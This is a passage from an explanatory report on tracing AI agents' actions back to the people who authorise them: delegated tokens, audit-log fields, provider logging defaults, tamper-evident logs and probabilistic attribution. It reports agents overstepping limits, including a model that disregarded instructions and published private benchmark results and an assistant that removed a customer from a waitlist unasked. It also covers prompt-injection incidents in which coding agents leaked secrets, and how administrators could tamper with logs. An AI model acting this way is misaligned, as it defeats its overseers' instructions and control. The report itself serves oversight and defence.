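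Anthropic calls its 80 percent figure conservative, partly because its system for attributing code to Claude "has gaps". So even a company that wants to count its model's work can't always tell which lines the model wrote.

Agents also run experiments. In one case, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude some text and access to a cluster where tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude spent about two hours working through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found the cause. Anthropic doesn't say whose login Claude used. If it was the engineer's, the cluster's log would list many of Claude's commands under the engineer's name.

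### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use the researcher's credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes this as a common form of credential sharing. It undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone took an action so that they can't credibly deny it. Services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Agents that operate a browser or a desktop are especially hard to distinguish from their users because they use the same on-screen controls.

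A service account has the opposite weakness, because the log shows that a program acted but not who asked it to. If a researcher without access to a restricted test set asks the team's agent to summarise it, the storage log shows only the agent reading files that it reads every day. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions gets to act for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, gives the example of a purchasing agent that an attacker uses to approve payments, leaving audit logs that look legitimate. Naming an owner for the account doesn't help much when a whole team instructs the agent through a chat channel, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* says that no popular protocol supports such agents.

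With a delegated token, the agent presents a credential that identifies both the person and the agent. These invented log lines show the same file access under each arrangement.

```
Borrowed credentials:
  user=mlee  action=read  file=evals/set-4

Service account:
  user=svc-eval-agent  action=read  file=evals/set-4

Delegated token:
  user=mlee  agent=eval-agent-17  grant=d-5521
  action=read  file=evals/set-4
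```

### Reading a delegated token

A delegated token is a short piece of signed data that the agent sends with each request. Most current designs build on OAuth, the standard that lets one website use a person's account on another without learning the password. A simplified token for the researcher Lee might look like this.

```
issuer:    login.lab.example
subject:   mlee
actor:     eval-agent-17
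audience:  evals-storage
scope:     read evals/set-4
issued:    2026-11-12 09:40
expires:   2026-11-12 18:00
token id:  d-5521
```

The token's subject is the person who authorised the work. The actor entry should identify one running copy of the agent, because Lee may have twenty working at once. ASD recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, since agents that share a key are as hard to tell apart as people who share one. The audience is the service that should accept the token, so a stolen token is useless elsewhere. The scope limits what the agent may do, and here it may only read one folder. The storage system refuses the token after six in the evening. An investigator can use the token's number to find the original grant, and Lee can use it to cancel this agent's access without stopping the others.

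How much the token proves about Lee depends on who signed it. If the login service signs, the signature shows only that the request for a token came from Lee's session, and a colleague at Lee's unlocked laptop could have made that request. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that the user sign instead. Their scheme has an identity token for the user, another for the agent, and a delegation token that the user signs. The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by a hash (a short fingerprint of the data), so that a service can check that all three belong together. Lee's own signature is better evidence, unless Lee leaves the signing key plugged into the laptop.

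The token doesn't contain Lee's instructions, so it would be identical whether Lee had asked the agent to look for errors in the test set or to find the most dangerous items in it. An investigator also needs the prompt to tell these requests apart.

Expiry times cause trouble when an agent works overnight. If the token lapses at six, the work stops. If the agent can renew it indefinitely, it may still be acting on Sunday under an approval Lee gave on Thursday morning. As a compromise, the agent can send a request to Lee's phone and carry on with other work until Lee answers. But NIST warns that people who get many such requests start approving them by reflex, which is also a weakness of two-party authorization.

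### When one agent starts another

Agents can divide a task and pass parts of it to other agents. ASD warns that they may do this in ways that operators can't always see. Suppose that Lee's grant allows the agent to delegate:

1. At 10:05, agent 17 starts agent 17b to summarise one file. It shows its token to the login service and requests a narrower one.
2. The service checks that the new permissions fit inside the old ones. It issues a token that lets 17b read that file until 11:00.
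3. The new token has Lee as its subject, 17b as its actor, and agent 17 as the agent that delegated to it.
4. At 10:20, agent 17b tries to open a second file. The storage system refuses, and its log entry shows the whole chain from 17b back to Lee.

If agent 17 had handed over its own token, the attempt would have been logged under agent 17. Lee would still be listed as the person responsible, but an investigator would be examining the wrong agent.

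Every transfer in this example goes through the login service, which gives the lab a central record and makes it easier to cancel access, but each new agent has to wait for a token. Other designs, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, are faster because they let an agent make a narrower token by itself. However, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation in such systems as largely unsolved, because a cancelled permission may already have passed to agents unknown to the issuer. One remedy is to limit each token to a fixed number of operations, which caps the damage even if the cancellation arrives late.

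An agent that works for two people complicates revocation further. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that treats permissions as a network of links. If Lee withdraws a permission, a shared agent keeps its access as long as a colleague's separate authorisation is still in place. This is practical, but the log then has to record whose authorisation the agent used for each action.

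Two common protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. According to *AIP* (2026), when one agent passes a task to another, neither protocol verifies the first agent's authority, limits the second agent's authority, or records the transfer. *AIP* proposes a chain of signed tokens to do all three.

### Stolen credentials and signed mandates

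A token with all the right fields is still weak evidence if a thief can copy it. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, examines five documented incidents involving the credentials of coding agents or developers:

- In 2025, a malicious bug report in a public code repository caused an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents.
- In 2026, a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents, which leaked the repository's secrets.
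- A series of exploits in 2025 and 2026 extracted tokens from coding agents or got around their safeguards, using content in the repositories the agents worked on.
- In 2025, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI tools already installed there to search for them.
- The Shai-Hulud worm stole developers' publishing tokens in 2025 and 2026 and used them to insert itself into packages that the victims maintained.

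Ganesan finds four kinds of failure across these cases. Any program on the machine could read the secrets and use them from anywhere. Safeguards ran inside the agent they were meant to restrain. Permissions were too broad and lasted too long. Finally, attribution was missing, because a service couldn't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's and nothing tied an action to the person who authorised it.

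Ganesan does not list missing attribution as a root cause of any individual incident, so the incidents are poor evidence that better attribution would have prevented any of them. They are more useful as a warning that the name in a log may not be that of whoever acted. When the worm published a package with a stolen token, the registry would presumably have recorded the maintainer as the publisher.

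Ganesan proposes a small program, separate from the agent, that keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware. A person signs a mandate with a passkey, a login credential usually protected by a fingerprint or PIN. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need fresh approval, whether it may delegate, and when the permission ends. The program then signs each permitted request and marks whether a person approved that specific action or it only falls within the mandate. An investigator could therefore tell whether Lee agreed to a particular upload or only to a day's work that included it.

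Nobody has tested the design. Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements of speed, usability or security. From reading the incident reports, Ganesan judged that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two. Two of the limits Ganesan acknowledges would matter in a research lab. First, most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, and an administrator could defeat the software check that Ganesan uses instead. Second, Ganesan's program directly detects only actions that need a credential. For local file edits, which make up much of a coding agent's work, it relies on reports from the software that runs the agent.

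Few tools are ready for any such scheme. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers (programs that give agents access to a tool or data source). Of those servers, 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth.

NIST is working on the problem but has not yet produced a standard. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in February how to tie an agent's identity to a person's and how to trace its actions back to human authorisation. They listed software development as a possible test case. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk in November. The listing still described the demonstration project as planned. For now, NIST advises giving agents their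 own identities, bound to the user or system that operates them, and using existing standards such as OAuth.

### Who answers for what an agent did

Suppose Lee asks an agent to find errors in a test set, and the agent uploads the whole set to a public website. Some people would hold Lee answerable for everything the agent does on Lee's behalf. Enterprise Security Tech, covering ASD's guidance, quotes industry commentator Surace, who says "every agent should have a human owner" who signs off on what it may do and what risks it may take. There are good reasons for such a rule. Lee chose to use an agent and could have asked for narrower permissions, and without the rule any insider could blame the software.

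On this view, the lab needs a fairly short record showing that Lee granted the permission, that the permission covered the upload and had not expired, and that an unbroken chain leads from the agent that acted back to Lee. A well-designed token supplies nearly all of this information.

The objection is that this blames people for things they could not have foreseen. ASD (2026) cites an Australian case in which an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. Transformer reports a similar incident inside a lab, in which an unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. It would be odd to discipline a researcher for a disclosure that the instructions had forbidden. Testing the task beforehand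 is only a partial defense because an agent may respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions, as ASD points out.

To judge what Lee could have foreseen, an investigator needs much more:

- the instructions as Lee wrote them
- the documents and web pages the agent read, in case one of them contained hostile instructions
- each step the agent took, in order
- the model's version and configuration
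- the text of any approval request that Lee accepted

Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly separate what a human intended from what an agent did. Such records are expensive to keep and tedious to read. ASD warns that agents' logs are large and often repetitive, and that when several agents share a task, it can be hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error.

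It seems fair to hold Lee responsible for giving the agent access in almost every case, including any permissions broader than the task required. Blame for the upload should depend on what Lee asked for and could reasonably have expected, and the token isn't evidence of either. A lab that disciplines people based on the token alone will sometimes punish the wrong person, as it would if it blamed a laptop's owner for what a colleague did on it while it was unlocked. It may also drive researchers back to shared service accounts, where their names don't appear. But if the lab doesn't keep the instructions given to the agent, a dishonest insider can claim the agent acted on its own, and nobody can disprove it.

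*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insider-risk programmes cover AI models as well as people. These programmes usually cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". A model with authorised access could also do such harm, but most of the programmes' definitions of an insider include only people. The memo concerns the US government and its contractors, but its argument applies equally well to an AI developer. It recommends testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and withdrawing their access when they behave in disqualifying ways.

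The memo goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. Much of its evidence comes from controlled tests, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may behave differently in ordinary use. Hundreds of copies of a model may also be running at once under different people's authority, so identifying the model narrows the search very little. Nor can a model be dismissed or prosecuted as a staff member can. The proposal would still improve investigations in one respect, by requiring investigators to consider from the start that the agent may have acted against its instructions, instead of leaving the researcher to raise this as a defense.

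## What is logged and how the log is protected

An audit log is a record that an organisation keeps for later review, showing who did what, to which system, when and with what result. If Lee's agent uploads a test set, investigators will have only the details the lab was recording at the time, and whoever is responsible may have tried to alter them.

### The fields of a useful record

Ten fields cover most of what an investigator will want to know about a request to a model or a file.

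| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Person | Whose identity did the system accept? |
| Device | Which machine sent the request, and whose is it? |
| Session | Which login did the request belong to, and how long before? |
| Credential | Which key or token came with the request, and who else could have had it? |
| Model version | Which model answered, with which system prompt? |
| Safeguards | Were the refusals and filters on or off? |
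| Action | What did the person or agent ask for, read or change? |
| Time | When did it happen, by a clock that the other logs share? |
| Result | Did the model answer, refuse or fail, and how much data came back? |
| Approval | Who agreed to it, and for what reason? |

For an agent, the record also needs the agent and grant numbers from its delegated token.

The fields for safeguards, result and approval are probably the easiest to forget, because a service runs fine without them. For example, one researcher might ask the public version of a model for a working exploit and get a refusal. Another might ask a helpful-only version for the same thing, for a project that a manager has approved, and get ten pages of code. Without those three fields, the two records would look much the same.

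Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, can log each call. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the record includes the time, the request number, the model, the caller's identity, and the full request and response. Bedrock fills in every field except some optional tags, so a researcher can't enter a colleague's name as the caller. But the caller's identity may be a role that several people use, and the record has no fields for the device, the safeguards or the approval. A lab that wants those fields has to add them at its own gateway.

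### Weights, calls and changes

Labs need to log access to weights, calls to models, and changes to the code and instructions that shape a model. These logs differ too much in size and content for a single policy to work well.

The log of access to weights covers every attempt to read, copy, export or load a weight file, and every change to the list of people who may do so. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* lists some such events for its customers, such as the creation or deletion of a permission on a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). Most reads in a lab are harmless, because a server loads the weights whenever it starts up. The log therefore has to separate reads by service accounts from reads by people, and record the number of bytes and their destination. People may generate only a few dozen entries a day, so a lab can keep those entries for years and have someone look at each one.

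The log of calls to models is much larger, since a single agent may make thousands of calls overnight. The difficult choice for this log is how much of the text to keep.

The change log covers training code, training data, filters and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request). Git, the most common software for tracking changes to code, stores an author's name with each change, but the author's own computer supplies that name. The login the server accepted when it received the change is better evidence of who made it. Settings stored outside the code repository are easier to miss. The flag that switched off filters and logging for Anthropic's contractors was one such setting. A useful change log would show who set it, when, and for which accounts.

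Investigators sometimes need more than one of these logs. If a model gives a dangerous answer to an ordinary question, the cause may be a colleague's change to the system prompt and not anything the person asking did wrong. An investigator can check this quickly if each call record identifies the exact version of the prompt and the change log shows who wrote that version.

### The fact of a call or its full text

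A lab can choose to record only who called which model, when, and how many tokens the call used. This is enough to notice that someone used a restricted model at three in the morning or made fifty times as many calls as usual, but not to distinguish a researcher who asked for an exploit from one who asked how to fix the same flaw. Without the text of the calls, a lab would struggle to prove misuse or to clear anyone. Anthropic's staff were able to dismiss the 62 unexplained contractor transcripts because they could read them.

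An obvious objection to keeping the text is its size. The estimate below assumes that a lab makes 1 million calls a day, including those by agents, and that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. An average call has 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, at four bytes per token, plus 1 kilobyte for the other fields. Agents usually resend the whole conversation at each step, so 19,000 of the input tokens repeat earlier text.

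| What the lab keeps | Size per call | Size per year | Monthly cost of holding one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fact of the call | 1 KB | 0.4 TB | $7 |
| The fact and any new text | 9 KB | 3.3 TB | $66 |
| The fact and the full text | 85 KB | 31 TB | $620 |

Storing the full text takes 85 times as much space but is still cheap. The same calls use 21 billion tokens a day, and even at ten cents per million tokens, running the model would cost about $63,000 a month. Storage costs about 1 percent of that. A lab that can pay for the calls can almost certainly afford to log their full text, although storing images and video or searching the text would add to the cost.

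Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* explains that customers can save money by recording a random fraction of calls. Sampling is adequate for measuring quality but poor for investigating people. If a lab records 10 percent of calls and an insider makes five harmful requests, the log has only about a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one of them.

A better reason to hesitate over storing full text is the risk, because the logs would contain unpublished research, passwords that people have pasted into prompts, and any dangerous answers the models gave. They would also reveal a good deal about the staff. A sensible compromise is to keep full text for helpful-only and unreleased models, where a single answer can do serious harm, and to log less for ordinary use of public models.

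### What providers let a lab record

Many labs also use other companies' models, and scientific laboratories may use only those. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty ways to govern models in use, based on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's documentation as of May 2026. "Authenticated account identity and request tracing" got the top rating, and all four companies offered it in some form.

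That rating is limited evidence about individual attribution, because it requires only that the basic technology is in commercial use, and it concerns the identity of the customer, not the individual researcher. Ansari also assessed each mechanism against different kinds of adversary. This one applied to six cases, and Ansari judged it adequate in two, partly adequate in two and inadequate in two. The readiness ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed on five.

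A mechanism can also be available but switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic give API customers logs that cover administrative actions, such as new keys and role changes, but not prompts or answers, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* and Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*.

| Provider | Text of calls from programs | Administrative events | How long the customer's log lasts |
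|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Off by default | In a separate service | Until the customer deletes the logging configuration |
| Google Cloud | Off by default | Always on for changes to settings | As long as the customer keeps the table |
| OpenAI | Not in the audit log | Off until an owner enables them | No fixed period |
| Anthropic | Not in the activity log | Off until the customer enables them | 6 years |

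A lab that leaves every setting at its default may have no copy of its own prompts, though the provider may have one. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. According to Ansari, Google keeps a similar log for 90 days, or 60 days for certain advanced models. Providers keep these logs to enforce their own rules, and a lab that discovers a problem six weeks later may be too late to ask for help.

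Logs can have gaps even when every logging option is turned on. Bedrock records only calls made through one of its entry points, so a program that uses another, such as the newer "mantle" address, leaves no invocation record. Bedrock saves any text over 100 kilobytes in a separate file, but only if the lab has set up a place for it. Google doesn't record a request or its response if together they exceed 10 megabytes. That is about 2.5 million tokens of plain text, but a few large images could reach it.

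Google's table of prompts and answers also has no dedicated column for the caller. To find out who made a call, a lab needs Google's Data Access audit logs, which Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information* says customers must enable separately. The table records roughly when the response came back. If a model takes ten minutes to respond, that could be ten minutes after Lee pressed the key, which matters if Lee left the room in between.

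Anthropic's activity log can identify a person by a stable user number, and can also record the network address and the program that sent the request. Logging starts only when the customer first enables it, so a lab that turns it on after an incident will have no record of the incident in that log. *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* explains that customers of Anthropic's business chat product can also retrieve conversations. Some of these customers can use Anthropic's inference hooks, which send each prompt to the customer's own security server before the model receives it. But for research programs that call a model directly, the lab's own gateway is the most dependable place to record the text.

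### Making changes to the log visible

A system administrator could copy a weight file and then edit the log to show a colleague's name. If the log is an ordinary file, nobody could tell. A tamper-evident log is designed to let an auditor detect a change or deletion, although the administrator can still make one.

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which produces a fingerprint of the data, typically 256 bits long, like those used in delegation tokens. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Finding another record with a given fingerprint would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

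In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value h₀. In the example below, the administrator changes the name in the second record. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
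|---|---|---|
| r₁: 14:03, mlee reads test set 4 | h₁ = 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| r₂: 14:10, admin2 copies weights (edited to "mlee copies weights") | h₂ = c41e | 7b02 |
| r₃: 14:15, jkim reads test set 2 | h₃ = 90d5 | e8f1 |

The edit changes h₂, which is used to calculate h₃, so h₃ changes too, as would every later hash in a longer log. If the administrator leaves the old hashes in place, an auditor who recalculates them will find a mismatch at the second record.

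A careful administrator would recalculate h₂ and h₃ as well, making the log consistent again. The only remaining evidence would be a copy of the original h₃ = 90d5 somewhere the administrator can't reach. Deleting the last record is even easier, because the first two records form a valid chain on their own. The lab therefore has to copy the newest hash off the machine regularly, for example to another department, an outside auditor, or a storage device that can't overwrite anything. The hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the records, so even an outsider can safely hold it.

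The more often a lab exports the log's newest hash, the fewer records an administrator can change without detection. At 1 million calls a day, hourly exports leave up to about 42,000 records open to undetectable changes, while exports every minute reduce that to about 700.

### Keys that change with every record

Some machines can't send their hashes anywhere for hours or days, such as a computer that a lab keeps off the network to test a dangerous model. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for this situation. The machine shares a secret starting key, A₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each record it does the following:

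1. It adds the record to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key, Aⱼ, to calculate an authentication code for the newest hash. Only someone with that key can produce the right code.
3. It calculates the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases the old one.

An attacker who takes over the machine after record 500 finds the key for record 501. The attacker can easily calculate later keys from it, but can't reverse the hash function to get key 500 or any earlier one, and so can't forge a code for an old record. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can calculate every key in order and check the whole log when the machine next connects.

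The design also encrypts each record with a key that depends on the record's type. The trusted computer can then give a reviewer the keys to only some types. For example, a lab could let a security analyst see who opened which file without letting them read anybody's prompts.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that attackers who control the machine can write whatever they like into new records. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, only reveal it later. They suggest preventing it with hardware such as write-once disks or a paper printout, and mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They also say that a machine with a fast, reliable connection should send each record to the trusted computer at once, which is the better choice for most of a lab's servers.

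For a lab worried about insiders, the more serious limit is that the machine has to be trustworthy when it writes the record. Kelsey repeated this caveat in an email that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*. An administrator who has controlled the logging machine since it was installed could have kept a copy of A₀.

### Proving that one record is in the log

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume the log's operator may be dishonest from the start. The operator must publish a signed summary of the log after each new record, and auditors collect these summaries and demand proof that they agree.

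The design uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. With four records, the operator hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. The next level has H(a || b) and H(c || d), and hashing those two together gives a single value at the top, the root. To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator supplies the record along with d and H(a || b). The auditor hashes the record to get c, hashes c with d, hashes H(a || b) with the result, and checks that the final value matches the published root. The operator had to supply two hashes for this proof, and doubling the number of records adds one more. A proof for a billion records needs about 30, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, they fit in less than a kilobyte.

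A plain hash chain needs far more data than a tree, because the auditor has to follow the chain from the record to the end. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach calculated that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was there, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day, which would be fast enough for the lab in the storage estimate.

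Short proofs are particularly useful in a dispute because a lab can show an accused researcher or a court that a record has been in the log since a given date, without disclosing other people's prompts.

These protections work only if someone checks the log. A dishonest operator could show one version to the auditor and another to an investigator, and the deception would go undetected unless the two compared their roots. Crosby and Wallach therefore say that programs sending records to the log should immediately pass each signed summary to the auditors, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

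Anthropic uses a log of this type for a related purpose. Its *Access Transparency* describes a service that tells business customers when Anthropic staff have looked at their prompts or answers. Anthropic also records each viewing in a signed, append-only log, which is still in beta, and customers can check the proofs on their own computers. Each record gives the time, a reason code, the message and the department, such as Safeguards, but never identifies the employee. A customer can prove that somebody in Safeguards opened a message, but only Anthropic could say who. The proofs also cover only the hashed fields, which exclude one of the identifiers in the customer's record.

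The service shows that tamper-evident logging of access to prompts is practical at a large AI company, but it is not evidence that Anthropic logs its researchers' own use of models in the same way. The signatures that Anthropic and Google put on parts of a model's reasoning are easy to mistake for this kind of protection. Ansari notes that they let the provider recognise its own output but don't let third parties verify where it came from.

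### True records of the wrong thing

A hash chain protects records only after they are logged. While the flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms was on, a hash chain over the company's logs would have passed every check, because the missing traffic would never have entered it. A lab could find such gaps in its gateway's log by comparing the log with the provider's request count. A lab that runs its own models could instead compare the log with the number of tokens its servers produced.

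A chain also doesn't make a record true. If a colleague uses Lee's unlocked laptop, the chain will preserve the wrong name. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* similarly distinguishes, for software logs, between checking that the operator behaved correctly and checking whether the entries are evidence of malicious activity. Good cryptography could even make things worse for Lee, because managers who hear that nobody could have tampered with the log may assume that the name in it is right.

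### Keeping administrators away from their own records

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can both do something wrong and hide it. For logs, the people who run a system should not be able to edit or delete its records, and the people who run the log store should not have access to the models. An insider would then need an accomplice on another team to misuse a model and hide it.

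Amazon Bedrock sends its logs only to storage in the same customer account, where a single administrator may control the models, the logging settings and the stored logs. A lab can fix this by immediately copying the logs to a second account run by a different team. On Google's service, one command turns off prompt logging for a model, so few people should have permission to run it, and any use should trigger an alert.

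Once an OpenAI customer has enabled audit logging, an owner can disable it only by contacting the company's support staff, so an insider would have to make a suspicious request to a stranger. Anthropic's activity log records each query made to it through the company's interface and the key used, which helps if the insider is the person whose job is to read the logs.

Another organisation can also hold a copy of the log. For Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Google Cloud can share prompts and answers with Anthropic in real time, in a way it calls tamper-proof. Nobody at the customer could then secretly edit both copies. Sharing starts only after the customer has agreed to a safety addendum and turned sharing on, and Google documents how to turn it off. A laboratory that does not want to share unpublished results this way could keep the text itself and send hashes to an outside auditor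 instead.

### How long to keep the records

Misuse can go undetected for a long time. The contractor flag stayed on for about eleven months, and an insider who poisons training data may go unnoticed until someone evaluates the finished model. A lab that deletes its logs after 90 days would have little evidence to investigate in either case. Keeping logs forever is also a poor choice, because old prompts remain just as embarrassing or dangerous if they leak.

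The logs of weight access and changes are small, so a lab can keep them for many years. At 50,000 entries a day and 1 kilobyte each, they come to about 18 gigabytes a year. The text of calls to restricted models should be kept for less time, but a year seems a reasonable minimum given the eleven-month gap at Anthropic. If a lab relies on its providers, the retention periods may not match, and it might be able to look up who created an API key five years ago but not what anyone did with it last month.

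OpenAI describes its customers' audit logs as immutable but doesn't promise how long it will keep them. It retains them on a "best-effort basis" and advises customers to export copies if they need the logs.

Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the usual solution is to put a hash of the prompt in the chain and store the prompt separately. The lab can then delete the prompt without breaking the chain, and if a copy turns up later, the lab can use the hash to check whether it is genuine. If a prompt is short, someone could guess the text and check the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the lab can add a long random number to the prompt before hashing and delete the number along with the prompt. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, an operator can also delete agreed types of old record and prove that nothing else has been deleted.

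A lawsuit or investigation can override any deletion schedule. OpenAI says it removes the inputs and outputs of API calls from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. A lab needs a way to suspend deletion for particular people or projects at short notice, or automatic deletion may remove evidence before lawyers have finished discussing it.

### The log as a target

A prompt log gathers in one place what an attacker would otherwise have to collect from hundreds of laptops. Runtime logs, which a program prints as it works, can be just as revealing, and developers often guard them less carefully.

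*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studied 972,546 public AI applications on three hosting platforms, Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. On Hugging Face, only an application's developer could see the button that opens its runtime log. But a public interface issued an access token for any public application, and any user of the site could read the whole log with that token. Logs on Replicate were also open to anyone who knew a task's 26-character identifier, which is too long to guess.

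The researchers then traced how data moved through the applications' code. They flagged 936 applications that appeared to print secrets such as API keys into their logs, although the developers had followed the platform's official advice on storing secrets. They checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 176 among the 936. They also found 9,372 applications whose code logged what users typed. In 5,755 of them the input was a prompt for a language model, in 138 it included credentials such as OpenAI keys, and in 62 it was personal medical information. These counts come from automated analysis of the code, so some will be wrong.

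The causes of log leaks are ordinary enough to occur anywhere, though public applications by hobbyists and small companies are not a good guide to how often a frontier lab leaks its logs. Developers print a variable to find a bug and forget to remove the line. Common web servers record the full address of every request by default, and the address sometimes contains a login token. Gu and colleagues found 15 applications whose logs exposed tokens that would have let a stranger take over the application and change its code.

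Leaks like these undermine attribution, because anyone who finds Lee's key in a log can make requests in Lee's name. Logs should contain a key's identifier and never the key itself. Software can also search each record for known secrets and mask them, as GitHub does in its automated build logs. It has to do this before calculating the hash, because removing a password afterwards would look like tampering. Masking will miss some secrets, particularly a password in the middle of an ordinary sentence, so a lab should also encrypt the text of prompts, limit who can decrypt it, and log each decryption.

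## From a log entry to a named person

Even a complete and unaltered log may identify only a key that eight people share. To work out which of them used it, an investigator has to combine pieces of evidence that each prove little, such as a network address, a door record or a spelling habit. The arithmetic for combining them is fairly simple, and it also shows how easily people overestimate the strength of their evidence.

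### Combining weak evidence

If k people hold a key and an investigator knows nothing else, each of them has a 1/k chance of having sent a particular request. With eight holders that is 12.5 percent, or odds of 1 to 7. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if one person had sent the request with how probable it would be if somebody else had:

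new odds = old odds × P(evidence if Lee sent it) / P(evidence if another holder sent it)

A ratio above 1 counts against Lee, and a ratio below 1 counts in Lee's favour.

Suppose somebody used a team key to ask for malware one Sunday afternoon, and Lee is one of the key's eight holders. The request came from the network address of Lee's laptop. If Lee sent it, the chance of seeing that address might be 0.9. If another holder sent it, the chance might be 0.03, because that person would have had to borrow the laptop or route traffic through it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30. The door system also recorded Lee's badge at one o'clock. The chance of that is 0.95 if Lee sent the request and 0.19 if someone else did, since Lee sometimes comes in on a Sunday anyway, so the ratio is 5.

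| Evidence so far | Odds that it was Lee | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lee is one of eight holders | 1 to 7 | 12.5% |
| The request came from Lee's laptop | 30 to 7 | 81% |
| Lee's badge opened the door | 150 to 7 | 96% |

These probabilities are invented, and a real investigator would have to estimate them. Some are easy to check. For example, a year of door records shows how often Lee works on Sundays. Others are little better than guesses, so it makes sense to try several values. If the ratio for the laptop is 10 instead of 30, the final figure is 88 percent, which is probably too low to justify dismissing anyone.

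Evidence can also help Lee. Suppose a camera shows Lee in the canteen when the request went out. For a typed request this would be close to an alibi, but a script can send a request while its author is away. If we therefore set the likelihood ratio at 1/20, the odds of 150 to 7 drop to about even.

Writing habits are particularly easy to overrate. Say the prompt contains an unusual spelling that Lee uses and that about one in ten researchers shares. The likelihood ratio is about 10, which on its own turns odds of 1 to 7 that Lee wrote the prompt into 10 to 7, or 59 percent. Concluding that the chance is 90 percent because only one in ten researchers shares the spelling is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The evidence is even weaker if an investigator goes through twenty of Lee's habits until one matches, because a search that long will often find a match for an innocent person.

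Another mistake is to assume that the list of key holders is complete. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the user was someone off the list, such as a former colleague who kept a copy of the key. Each of the eight listed holders then starts with an 11.25 percent chance of being the user. If investigators clear seven of them, the probability that the eighth was the user is 11.25 / (11.25 + 10), or 53 percent, rather than 100 percent.

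### What an unlocked desk does to the sum

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, given who sent the request. They are not independent if colleagues can use Lee's unlocked laptop. In a team that often leaves screens open, the chance that another holder would use Lee's laptop might be 0.3 instead of 0.03, which cuts the first ratio from 30 to 3. A colleague can sit down at Lee's open laptop only if it is in the office, which usually means that Lee came in that day. The door record would therefore exist whoever was typing, so its ratio is close to 1. The odds are then 3 to 7, and the probability that it was Lee falls from 96 percent to 30 percent.

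The log entries are identical in both versions, but the team behaves differently, so investigators should ask how the team works before they settle on a suspect. People may be reluctant to admit that they leave their screens open, especially if the lab punishes it.

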